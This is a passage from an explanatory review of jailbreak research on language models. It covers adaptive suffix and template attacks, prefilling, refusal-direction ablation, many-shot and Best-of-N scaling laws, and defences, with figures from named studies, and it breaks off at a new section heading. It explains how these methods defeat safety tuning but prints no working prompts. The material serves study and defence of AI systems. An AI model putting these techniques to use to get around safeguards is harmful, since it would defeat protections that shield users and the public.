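| Llama 3 8B | Supervised fine-tuning, then human feedback | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The two Zephyr models are the best comparison because the DPO model is the other model with further preference training. With the instruction, the suffix succeeded five times as often on the model without preference training. Removing that one sentence lowered the success rate on that model and raised it on the DPO model, reducing the gap from 76 percentage points to 21. The instruction offers two replies, agreement or "I don't know", and the second may have given the DPO model an easy way to decline.

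The Base64 results are harder to believe. Encoded requests succeeded 96.2% of the time on Zephyr SFT with the instruction and never without it. That model derives from Mistral 7B, and Maddula found that a Mistral 7B model misunderstood nearly all Base64 requests. Many of the replies counted as successes may have begun with the agreeing phrase and continued with something unrelated to the request.

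Both studies suggest that preference training makes models harder to attack, but HarmBench shows that it isn't enough on its own. Zephyr 7B, which was trained with DPO to be helpful, answered 83.0% of direct requests. Starling 7B's preference training did reward harmlessness, yet in HarmBench it answered 65.0% of direct requests and 89.0% with a GCG suffix. Meade and colleagues found almost no harmful replies from a later version of Starling. The content of the training data and the weight developers give to refusing probably matter at least as much as the choice of algorithm.

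Machado and colleagues conclude more modestly that a single success rate from a single prompt format can mislead. They reviewed 40 earlier papers on jailbreaks and found that only four used statistical tests or similar measures, and some of those four didn't apply them to success rates.

### When the attack is fitted to the model

All of these comparisons have a weakness in common. A benchmark measures how a model responds to the attacks in it, while a real attacker can choose something else. If A is the set of attacks in a benchmark and B is a larger set that contains A, then for any model

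best ASR over A ≤ best ASR over B

A low score therefore shows that certain attacks failed, and a new attack can raise the best success rate but not lower it. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, showed how large the increase can be. They adapted their attack to each model instead of running the same one on all of them.

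For most targets, the researchers combined a hand-written template with a 25-token suffix. They found the suffix by random search, a simpler method than GCG. Random search changes a few neighbouring tokens at random and keeps the change if it makes the model more likely to begin its reply with an agreeing word. The attacker needs to see that word's probability but not the model's weights. The researchers also used "self-transfer", starting the search for a hard request from a suffix that worked on an easier one.

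The researchers tested 50 AdvBench requests and counted a success only if GPT-4, acting as judge, gave the reply 10 out of 10. They gave the Llama models a system prompt that makes them more resistant to jailbreaks. On Llama 2 7B, the template alone succeeded 0% of the time. Adding random search raised this to 50%, and adding self-transfer raised it to 100%. The same combination reached 100% on the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions, where HarmBench's best attacks had succeeded less than 40% of the time.

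Andriushchenko and colleagues also broke the R2D2 model, which they noticed was especially sensitive to prompts containing an example of a harmful reply for it to imitate. A template built around such an example, together with random search, succeeded on all 50 requests. R2D2 had been trained to resist only a different family of attacks.

Some of the difference between 34.5% and 100% on Llama 2 7B comes from how the tests were run. HarmBench used different requests and a different judge, and its GCG attack had no template. Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 rounds of search per request and up to ten restarts, though a single restart was enough for Llama 2 7B. Their 100% for some Claude models relied on prefilling, a feature of Anthropic's developer interface that let users write the beginning of the model's reply. This gives the attacker more control than an ordinary message.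 They also found that about 20% of the successes recorded for Claude 2.1 were errors by the judge.

Safety tuning still had an effect. The template that failed completely on Llama 2 succeeded on all 50 requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, without a suffix. To attack Llama 2, the researchers needed thousands of queries, access to token probabilities and some knowledge of which requests were easy. Safety tuning made a successful attack harder and put it out of reach of someone who only copies a prompt from a website, but it was still possible for a person with time and suitable access.

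By late 2026, newer models had long since replaced every model in these comparisons, and the success rates are of historical interest. Researchers still use HarmBench as a source of requests, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes it as especially valuable for safety training that alternates between attack and defence. Newer tests, such as those by Feffer and colleagues and by Timm and colleagues, also involve more effort on the attack. But Timm and colleagues still used static templates in July 2026, so the objection from adaptive attacks also applies to those templates' failures.

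## What safety tuning changes inside a model

Researchers use open-weight models to study what happens inside a model when an attack works, which success rates don't show. They compare a tuned model with its base model, measure the network's internal activity as it processes a prompt, and change that activity to see the effect. Most of this work uses models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

### The first few tokens

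Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with and without safety tuning. They took 330 harmful requests and used a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo to write a harmful answer to each. Both versions of a model then read the request and the answer so far, and predicted the next token. At each position k, the researchers measured the difference between the two predictions as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

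D(k) = sum over all tokens v of p(v) × log[p(v) / q(v)]

Here p(v) is the probability that the tuned model gives to token v after the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the answer, and q(v) is the base model's probability for the same token. The divergence is zero if the predictions are identical.

Suppose the toy model that refuses breakfast recipes has two options for its first token. The tuned version gives "Sorry" a probability of 98% and "Sure" 2%, while the base version gives them 10% and 90%. The divergence between the two versions is 2.16. Ten tokens into a pancake recipe, the tuned version gives "flour" 60% and "milk" 40%, while the base version gives each 50%. The divergence there is only 0.02.

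The real models showed the same pattern. The tuned model's predictions diverged from the base model's much more over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later on, when the two models' predictions were similar.

A second experiment tested whether the opening words of a refusal could make a model safe on their own. The tuned Llama model began its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the tuned Gemma model began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Qi and colleagues gave the base models openings like these and let them continue the replies. GPT-4 then judged whether the replies were harmful.

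| Opening supplied | Llama 2 7B base, harmful replies | Gemma 7B base, harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The tuned models gave harmful replies to 0% and 2.1% of the requests without being given any opening words, so a refusal opening of five or six words brought the base models close to the same level. The base models had already learned in pretraining that text which begins as a refusal usually continues as one. The experiment shows that safety tuning could therefore succeed on ordinary tests just by making such an opening likely, and the divergence measurements suggest that the tuning of both models relied on this shortcut. Qi and colleagues call the result "shallow safety alignment".

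Ordinary safety training does little to teach a model to refuse once it has begun a harmful reply. People who write example replies don't start to explain something dangerous and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, and once nearly all its replies to harmful requests open with a refusal, few harmful openings remain to penalise.

When the researchers started the tuned Llama model's reply with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, the rate was 57.0%, so the first five accounted for most of the effect. Chat users usually can't write the start of the reply, but telling the model to open with agreement, or adding an optimised suffix to the prompt, can have a similar effect.

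An instruction can suppress refusals without mentioning agreement. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions about hazardous knowledge that it usually refused to answer. Telling the model to reply with a single letter, as in a multiple-choice exam, cut the estimated probability of a refusal from about 0.5 to 0.05. Assigning it a role without that instruction left the probability between 0.34 and 0.52.

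### Teaching a model to stop halfway

Qi and colleagues then trained the tuned Llama model to refuse even after starting a harmful answer. They used 256 examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the model learned to refuse immediately, and otherwise it learned to refuse after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. For the toy model, such a reply might read "Mix the flour with I can't help with that". The researchers also trained the Llama model on harmless instructions paired with its own earlier responses, to keep it useful.

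| Attack on Llama 2 7B | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG suffix, the same 330 requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, the same 330 requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model became only slightly less useful. Its win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5% on AlpacaEval, which compares replies to ordinary instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. That test provides little evidence about whether the model also began to refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous.

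The largest improvement was against attacks that supply the start of the model's answer, which closely resemble the new training examples. Suffix attacks are a better test of whether the training generalises, and they still worked on almost a fifth of requests. HarmBench's R2D2 model also did best against the kind of attack used to train it.

Fine-tuning the original Llama model on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. Its predictions for the first few tokens changed most. The model with deeper refusals was still vulnerable to this kind of fine-tuning, though often less so.

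Later work suggests that standard methods still produce shallow refusals. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed unsafe text at each position in a reply. Between positions 20 and 100, suppression averaged 3.3 with standard direct preference optimisation and 9.0 with a version trained in stages. The staged version also better resisted attacks that supply the beginning of the reply.

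### A direction for refusal

These experiments compare the models' predictions, while *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) examines the internal activity behind a refusal. At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. This list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a concept may correspond to a direction.

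Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, describe how to find the refusal direction:

1. Run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones.
2. Record the activations at a token that comes after the user's text, where the chat format marks the end of the user's turn.
3. Average the activations for each set and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one.
4. Scale the result to length 1.

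In symbols, with μ for an average:

r = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

Imagine that the toy model has only two activations. Breakfast requests average (5, 2) and other requests average (1, 2). The difference is (4, 0), so the direction is (1, 0). To erase it from an activation h, the researcher subtracts the part of h that lies along r:

h′ = h − (h · r) r

Removing the component along r = (1, 0) moves a pancake request from (6, 3) to (0, 3). Adding 4r to a weather question at (1, 2) moves it to (5, 2), the average for breakfast requests.

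Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Erasing the direction associated with refusal made the models stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. These results show that activity along the direction causes refusals, whereas a correlation alone could mean that it only accompanies them.

Someone with the weights can remove the refusal direction permanently, as in the ablation described earlier, but a jailbreak prompt has to reduce activity along it through text alone. Arditi and colleagues found that a successful suffix does this. According to *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026), the suffix also redirects the attention heads that contribute to the refusal direction. Attention heads are the parts of a network that bring information from other tokens to the current one, so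 if they stop drawing on the harmful request, less of what triggers a refusal reaches the end of the prompt.

*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* found that a pattern of refusal-related activity earlier in the process often persisted even when GCG suffixes had suppressed the final refusal signal.

Wang et al. (2025), in *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, found that a refusal direction taken from one safety-tuned language also worked in others, which supports the idea of a common direction.

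### Recognising harm without refusing

A direction calculated from harmful and harmless requests might represent harm, refusal or a mixture of the two. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated harm from refusal by looking at the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the chat format's markers.

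The model's mistakes were the most informative cases. When it answered a harmful request, its internal state at the end of the request resembled its state for other harmful requests, but by the end of the prompt it resembled its state for harmless requests that it answered. Harmless requests that it wrongly refused showed the reverse pattern. The state at the end of the request therefore seems to reflect what the model was asked, and the state at the end of the prompt what it is about to do.

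To test this causally, Zhao and colleagues added a question to harmless requests asking whether the prompt could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the model's activations along the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. The researchers replied that their "refusal" label was mainly functional, and that the refusal direction may simply make refusal words more likely. "No" is such a word, so steering along that direction could have produced it regardless of the model's assessment of harm. The experiment shows that the harmfulness and refusal directions have different effects, but it is weaker evidence that the refusal direction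 left the assessment unchanged.

Chua and colleagues applied the distinction to three attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, looking only at prompts that had succeeded. The attacks were DAN and PAIR, described earlier, and CodeAttack, which disguises the request as a programming task.

| Attack | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
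| PAIR | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| CodeAttack | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

DAN fits the account by Zhao and colleagues well, since the harm signal remained while the refusal signal fell. PAIR is harder to explain because its prompts succeeded even though the refusal direction was active. Whether the model refuses may depend on how strong that activity is, or the direction may not capture everything that determines the reply. The weak harm signal for PAIR may also be partly accurate, because the method rewrites requests and can remove some of the harmful wording.

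With all three attacks, signs of harm reappeared as the model wrote the answer, too late to stop it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that these signs are easiest to read if researchers insert, partway through an answer, the markers that normally introduce the assistant's turn. At those markers, harmful and harmless answers became easier to tell apart as the answer went on.

Chua and colleagues used these findings to train models so that harm and refusal signals would rise together, both in the prompt and during the answer. This cut the average attack success rate by a factor of 4.67 on Llama 3.1 8B and 4.75 on Qwen 2.5 7B. The training also included ordinary refusal examples, so linking the two signals may not account for the whole improvement.

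Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, studied prompts that models answered only because their reply had been started for them with words of agreement. A probe (a small classifier that reads a model's activations) gave these prompts harm scores of 0.91 to 0.98, as high as the prompts the models refused. Strengthening the harm direction during the first half of the reply restored refusals 42% of the time, about as often as strengthening it throughout (41%). Strengthening it only at the very start restored them 9% of the time. The early part of a reply therefore matters most, but in these small models the decision whether to refuse wasn't confined to the first token or two.

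*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026), however, found that effective jailbreaks noticeably reduced a model's internal signs that a request is harmful. It also used a "jailbreak vector" calculated from one class of attack to weaken attacks of quite different kinds, which suggests a common mechanism. The findings may disagree partly because the methods differ, since a harm direction taken from one position in the prompt can contain some of the refusal signal. There may also be real differences between attacks, as with DAN and PAIR.

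### Whether one mechanism explains every jailbreak

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of a common mechanism. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and collected 10,800 attempts. (The total probably includes the 300 requests without an attack, since 35 methods would give only 10,500.) They then trained probes on the activations at the prompt's last token to predict whether an attempt would succeed.

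When the training data included the same attack methods as the test, the probes were right at least 70% of the time on all five models and more than 80% of the time on three. On a method left out of training, average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. This suggests that successful jailbreaks do not all produce the same internal pattern at the end of the prompt, because a probe trained on some methods should then have detected the others.

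Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to change the models' behaviour. On average, the models complied with 21.0% of 100 plain harmful requests. Pushing activations along the direction found by a linear probe raised this to 27.8%, while using a probe that could learn curved boundaries raised it to 41.0%. This suggests that a single direction misses part of what makes a jailbreak succeed, although the researchers caution that their probes may have missed a universal feature.

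None of this contradicts the finding that erasing one direction stops refusals, because many different causes can act through the same final step. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) supports a similar view. It found different directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and those caused by missing information, yet steering a model along any of them produced a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. It explains this by a shared core plus features specific to each kind. *Minionese* (2026) describes another challenge to the single direction, from researchers who found families of directions that can each control refusal.

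Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause of each jailbreak's success separately instead of seeking a general explanation. Their method starts with a harmful request that the model refused and a jailbreak prompt that got the same request answered. It then copies small pieces of the model's internal activity from the refused request into the jailbreak, one at a time, until the model refuses again. Each piece belongs to one token and one feature, a direction in that activity that researchers can try to interpret from the kinds of text that activate it.

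On Llama 3.1 8B, an average of six to eight changes in the early layers restored the refusal. Two older methods usually failed even after 20 changes. In one example, a template told the model it was in "Developer Mode". Two changes in a middle layer restored the refusal. One strengthened a feature that responds to harmful requests, and the other weakened a feature that responds to harmless requests for computer code. The template seems to have worked both by hiding the harm and by making the request look like routine programming.

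That interpretation comes from a single prompt. When Kumar and Ahuja repeated the analysis in an earlier layer, the last of five changes restored the refusal by strengthening a feature associated with harmless questions. They could not explain this result. Their main test counts a refusal as restored if the reply's first token matches that of the original refusal. But a reply can begin like a refusal and still turn harmful, as Promptfoo points out in *Jailbreaks Causally Suppress Refusal Representations*, its catalogue entry about the paper.

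### Why a template can work where a direct request fails

In a tuned model, a direct harmful request produces a strong harm signal and activates the refusal direction by the end of the prompt. The model then opens with words that usually lead to a full refusal. A template can interrupt this sequence by disguising the harm, weakening the link between harm and refusal, or demanding an opening that rules out a refusal. These methods fit the two causes of failure that Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

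Chowdhury and colleagues measured the link directly. They placed harmful requests in four role-play templates and compared each one with a harmless request on the same topic. Let r be the average difference in activity between harmful and harmless requests without a template, and δ the same difference inside one. Their score is

ρ = (δ · r) / ‖r‖²

A score of 1 means the template left the difference along r at full strength, and 0 means it removed the difference. In three models, templates that overcame a refusal scored 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the start of the answer. When the model still refused, the score at the start of the answer was 0.26 to 0.30. The harmful request was still recognisable, but much less of the difference reached the start of the answer.

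The models refused 41.0% to 99.4% of requests without the templates, depending on the model and the set of requests, and 0% to 10.4% with them. For three of the four models, the researchers also removed a short system prompt when they added the template, so this comparison doesn't isolate the template's effect. Restoring the missing difference at the start of the answer brought refusals back, in some settings for 100% of the requests that the template had unlocked. That figure is optimistic because the researchers calculated and tested the correction on the same requests.

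A separate experiment kept the system prompt constant and added parts of the templates one at a time. Adding a fictional scenario to the closing instructions, which set the task and the form of the answer, raised harmful compliance by 38.4 percentage points. Adding the closing instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7 points. Adding a persona when both were already present produced the smallest increase, 12.4 points, although the persona is often the most noticeable part of a role-play template.

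As in HarmBench, results varied greatly from model to model. The five models tested by Kirch and colleagues differ widely in how easily the 35 methods got through:

| Model | Success of the median method | Success of the best method | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2% | 14% | Agreeing opening |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 40% | Developer mode template |
| Gemma 7B | 4% | 35% | Request for an encyclopedia article |
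| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10% | Over 60% | Agreeing opening |
| Mistral 8B | 26% | Over 90% | AIM role play |

Jailbreaks worked best on Mistral 8B, which had no explicit safety tuning, whether measured by the median method or the best one. The median method had very little effect on the Llama and Gemma models, while the best one did up to ten times as well. Safety tuning evidently blocked most ways of jailbreaking those models, but not all.

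The internal evidence is much more useful for explaining why a jailbreak worked than for predicting whether one will. Developers can't yet calculate from a new template's parts whether it will succeed, and the probes' poor results on unfamiliar methods show why. Strengthening the refusal signal everywhere isn't a simple remedy, because it can also make models refuse harmless requests. When Chowdhury and colleagues pushed activations back towards their state without the scenario, those refusals rose by 33.5 percentage points on Llama 3.1 8B and 87.4 on Gemma 2 9B.

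## How success grows with longer prompts and repeated attempts

An attacker without a good template can still make a prompt much longer or send many versions of it. Both approaches use computing power in place of skill. Researchers have found that success rises along a fairly smooth curve as prompts get longer or attempts increase, so they can estimate what a larger attack would achieve.

### Hundreds of invented examples

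During 2023, the longest prompts that leading models could handle grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, filled the extra room with invented dialogue. To attack the toy model that refuses breakfast recipes, they would write hundreds of exchanges, called "shots", in which an assistant explains how to make waffles, porridge and omelettes. They would then ask about pancakes. The model picks up the pattern and continues it, just as it can learn to translate from a few pairs of English and French words. This is called in-context learning.

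On Claude 2.0, the attack never worked with 5 examples but worked consistently with 256, on tasks ranging from insulting the user to producing violent or deceitful content. For requests about harmful topics such as weapons and disinformation, the success rate was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. The researchers also gave five models yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy. About 128 examples were enough to make GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B adopt the harmful answers, although wrongly answering "yes" is much less serious than giving instructions for a weapon.

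The examples didn't have to match the topic of the final request. For requests involving deception, a mix of examples from all the other harmful topics worked about as well as matching ones, while examples only about discrimination failed. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know anything about the subject in advance, and might be able to reuse one varied set of examples as a template.

Anil and colleagues measured how likely the model was to give a particular harmful answer after n examples. This can reveal progress even while the attack still nearly always fails. The average followed a power law:

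−average log p = C × n^(−α) + K

Here p is the probability of the harmful answer, so a lower value on the left side of the equation means a more effective attack. C sets the starting point, α sets how quickly the curve falls, and K is a floor. If K is zero, the curve is a straight line with steepness α on a graph with logarithmic scales. Harmless tasks such as answering trivia questions followed the same kind of law, which supports the idea that the attack relies on ordinary in-context learning. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had steeper curves and needed fewer examples.

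### Why the slope matters more than the starting point

Anil and colleagues tracked the curve during ordinary safety tuning, and then during training on harmless replies to many-shot prompts. In both cases the starting point rose, so a harmful answer became less likely without examples, but the slope barely changed. (One caption in the paper describes the intercept as falling. The main text describes it as rising, which fits the drop in harmful answers.)

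Suppose the toy model gives a recipe once C × n^(−α) falls to 1. With C = 8 and α = 0.5, the attacker needs 64 examples. If tuning doubles C, that number rises to 256. If tuning halves α instead, it rises to 4,096. Raising C only helps until the attacker writes a longer prompt, so it may be enough for a model that accepts only short prompts but not for one that accepts prompts as long as several novels.

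In a later experiment, training did change the slope. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples, a mix of ordinary conversations and many-shot attacks followed by proper replies. On three of four test sets, adding shots no longer made a harmful answer more likely. The model also refused fewer harmless requests than before.

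The length of the training prompts may explain the disagreement. Anil and colleagues trained on prompts with up to ten shots and tested with up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 65 shots and tested with up to 48, so they never tested their model on prompts longer than the longest it was trained on. On the fourth test set, where the slope became flatter but didn't disappear, they projected that the attack would start to work at around 256 shots. Tuning can flatten the curve, but nobody has shown that the improvement lasts for prompts much longer than those used in training.

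In-context learning may also be only part of the explanation. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tested prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and found that length mattered more than content. Even repeated examples or random text could get past a model's safety training. Random text contains no pattern of compliance to learn, so long prompts seem to weaken refusals in some other way too, which training a model to resist invented dialogues might not fix.

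### Thousands of small variations

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) kept the request short and repeated it. Their program randomly changes capitalization, scrambles the letters within words and swaps in wrong characters, so the toy model might receive "hOw dO I mkae pancakEs". GPT-4o judges each reply, and the program tries new alterations until one succeeds or it reaches a limit of N attempts. The program doesn't learn from failures, so the attack needs no skill or access to the model's internals.

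The researchers used 159 direct requests from HarmBench and checked every apparent success by hand. They counted a reply as a success if it gave relevant harmful information, even if it was incomplete. With 10,000 attempts per request, the attack succeeded on 89% of requests with GPT-4o, 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. A single direct request succeeded 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and never on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Much of the gain came in the first 100 attempts, which were enough to succeed on 50% of requests with GPT-4o and 41% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 100-attempt run on GPT-4o cost about $9.

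These results also fit a power law:

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet give a ≈ 3.2 and b ≈ 0.28, so each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies −log(ASR) by about 0.53. The curve through them gives success rates of 62% at 1,000 attempts and 88% at 100,000. Hughes and colleagues fitted curves to the first 1,000 attempts and used them to predict the results at 10,000. For text, the predictions were off by 4.4 percentage points on average. For the most vulnerable models, they were consistently too low.

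The alterations matter because they make the model's replies more varied. Sending the same request 500 times unaltered was far less effective than altering it each time. But no particular alteration seems to be special. When the researchers sent successful prompts again, they got a harmful reply only 15% to 46% of the time, depending on the model. Many of the successes were therefore partly luck, whereas a good template works repeatedly.

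### From a 1% chance to 63%

An independent 1% chance per attempt becomes 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, over 100 attempts. In practice, the chance varies from one request to another, and an average of 1% can lead to very different results:

| Chance of getting each recipe from the toy model | Average chance per attempt | Recipes obtained within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for every recipe | 1% | 63% |
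| 2% for half of them, zero for the rest | 1% | 43% |
| 10% for one in ten, zero for the rest | 1% | 10% |

In the last two cases, a run of failures lowers the estimated chance that the next attempt will succeed. After 50 failures, the recipe is probably one of the impossible ones, so the next attempt has less than a 1% chance of success. The attempts are independent only if the attacker already knows how hard the request is. Hughes and colleagues found that difficulty depends partly on the request itself, since the same requests tended to be hard for different models (with correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8).

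*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the power law by differences in difficulty between requests. In a reanalysis of the Best-of-N data, the chance that all N attempts at a single request failed fell exponentially, as (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. The average over all requests fell much more slowly because a few had a tiny p and kept failing over many attempts. A power law appears when the benchmark contains the right mixture of such requests. For Llama 3 8B, there was no group of very hard requests, and the success rate rose faster than a power law.

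The judge's errors accumulate in the same way, so the manual checks by Hughes and colleagues were essential. Such errors could also accumulate in the automated template searches by Yu and colleagues.

### The "safety net" measure

Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, treat an attack as safety tuning in reverse. Their method, LIAR, has GPT-2, a small model with no safety tuning, write N different continuations of a harmful request, and keeps the one that best elicits a harmful answer. They prove that the gap between this attack and the best possible attacker of the same type is at most

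D / (N − 1)

where D measures how much the best attacker's text differs from GPT-2's ordinary output. Going from 11 attempts to 101 cuts this limit to a tenth. The result doesn't guarantee a jailbreak, since even the best attacker of this type might fail. In tests with 100 attempts, LIAR succeeded on 96% of requests with Llama 3.3 70B and 37% with GPT-4.1. Those figures are probably too high because the scoring relied on keyword matching.

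The same theory provides a measure of resistance, which Beetham and colleagues call the "safety net". If a safety-tuned model were retrained to be as harmful as possible while staying close to its original behaviour, it might still be less harmful than a fully unsafe model. The safety net is this difference in harmfulness, and a large one means that some of the original safety survives. The theory predicts that models with a larger safety net are harder to jailbreak. It assumes that harmfulness and safety can each be represented by a single score.

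The researchers can't measure this difference directly, so they estimate an upper limit on it. They add ten GPT-2 continuations to each request and measure how much these change the likelihood of a reply that begins with "Sure". Models with higher estimated limits, such as Llama 2 7B, tended to resist attacks better, but Pythia 7B had a fairly high limit and was easy to attack, possibly because a high upper limit doesn't guarantee a large safety net. The estimate may be useful during training as a first check that takes little compute, but it can't replace testing with real attacks.

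### The trap model and the drifting exponent

Since 2025, several teams have tested whether the Best-of-N power law holds. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) assumed that the chances of success on different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. This leads to a power law for the share of requests on which all N attempts fail. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted success rates at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for a method that treated each request's observed success rate as its true rate.

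They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1 mini, a program that writes suffixes did better than random alterations on one attempt, but the alterations overtook it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, the success rate according to an automated judge was 93% for the alterations and 75% for the suffixes. A test with one attempt per request would therefore have misranked the two attacks for an attacker willing to keep trying.

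Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that without an added suffix, the share of requests that had not yet succeeded fell as a power law in the number of attempts. With a suffix, that share fell exponentially on weaker models such as Llama 3.2 3B. They suggest that a strong suffix gives even the hardest requests some minimum chance of success on each attempt, so all of them succeed before long.

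In September 2026, Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argued that there was no fixed power law to begin with. His trap model borrows from the physics of glass, in which a particle stays trapped until a random jump carries it over a barrier. The chance that an altered request gets a harmful answer is

p = e^(−A − H/T), up to a maximum of 1

A is a barrier that is fixed for each request, H is an extra barrier that varies randomly with each alteration, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the language model's replies are. With A = 2, H = 1 and T = 1, the chance of success is 5%. An alteration with H = 0.2 raises it to 11%. Under the model's assumptions, A follows a bell curve across requests, and low values of H are more common than high ones. Five numbers describe a language model's resistance: the average and spread of A, the average and spread of a quantity that sets the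 typical size of H for each request, and the correlation between the two quantities.

The trap model predicts that the exponent rises slowly as attempts accumulate. Biroli tested this on open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, using up to 10,000 alterations of each of 400 requests. In his main example, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 after a few hundred. With an exponent of 0.1, doubling the attempts removes about 7% of the remaining failures, and with an exponent of 2 it removes 75%. When fitted to the first 100 alterations, the trap model predicted later results more accurately than a power law or the method used by Feng and colleagues.

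Biroli attributes the exponential fall in his data to the limited number of requests. Once every request but the hardest has succeeded, the curve reflects only that one. This may not explain the results Halder and colleagues obtained with suffixes, which Biroli's main experiments didn't include.

For a typical request, the fitted barriers also imply a success rate of about 49% per alteration on the untuned Qwen2.5 7B, but only 1.2% on the tuned version. These rates are rough, because most experiments added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt instead of changing letters, and Biroli adjusted the noise for each model. Human reviewers also found that only 14% of the replies the main judge flagged on one model were harmful. The predictions remained accurate with stricter judges, so the shape of the curve is more trustworthy than the rates.

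Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran measured effort in computing power instead of attempts and fitted yet another curve, which rises and then levels off. There is strong evidence that persistence makes jailbreaks more likely to succeed, but forecasts far beyond the tested range depend on which curve a researcher chooses.

### Limits, detection and training

Limiting attempts would help, and a provider could argue that no real user sends 10,000 scrambled versions of one question. Beetham and colleagues acknowledge that strict limits could make LIAR impractical. But the limit would have to be very low, because the curve for Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives a success rate of about 18% after ten attempts, and an attacker could spread attempts over several accounts.

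Attackers can also reduce the number of attempts they need by combining methods. Hughes and colleagues tested a set of 100 invented examples on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it succeeded on only 6.3% of requests when used alone. Adding it to Best-of-N cut the attempts needed to reach a 74% success rate from about 6,000 to 274.

Repetition and scrambled spelling are easy to notice, and *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (2025) proposes evaluating each prompt before the model answers it. This check is an external safeguard and does not improve the model's built-in safety. For many-shot prompts, a provider can remove the markers that make invented dialogue look like a real conversation. Removing them was enough to stop the attack on three of Ackerman and Panickssery's four test sets, even when the attacker substituted made-up markers.

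Anil and colleagues also found that a written warning placed before and after the prompt cut the success of a 205-shot attack on Claude 2.0 from 61% to 2%, whereas adding examples of refusals cut it only to 54%. They didn't measure how the warning affected harmless requests.

The Best-of-N researchers told other leading developers about the attack before publishing it, according to their online post, *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. Feng and colleagues found that it still worked on GPT-4.1 mini, which OpenAI released a few months later. That model is now old, and none of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, so current success rates could be much lower.

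## Whether a jailbroken answer is any good

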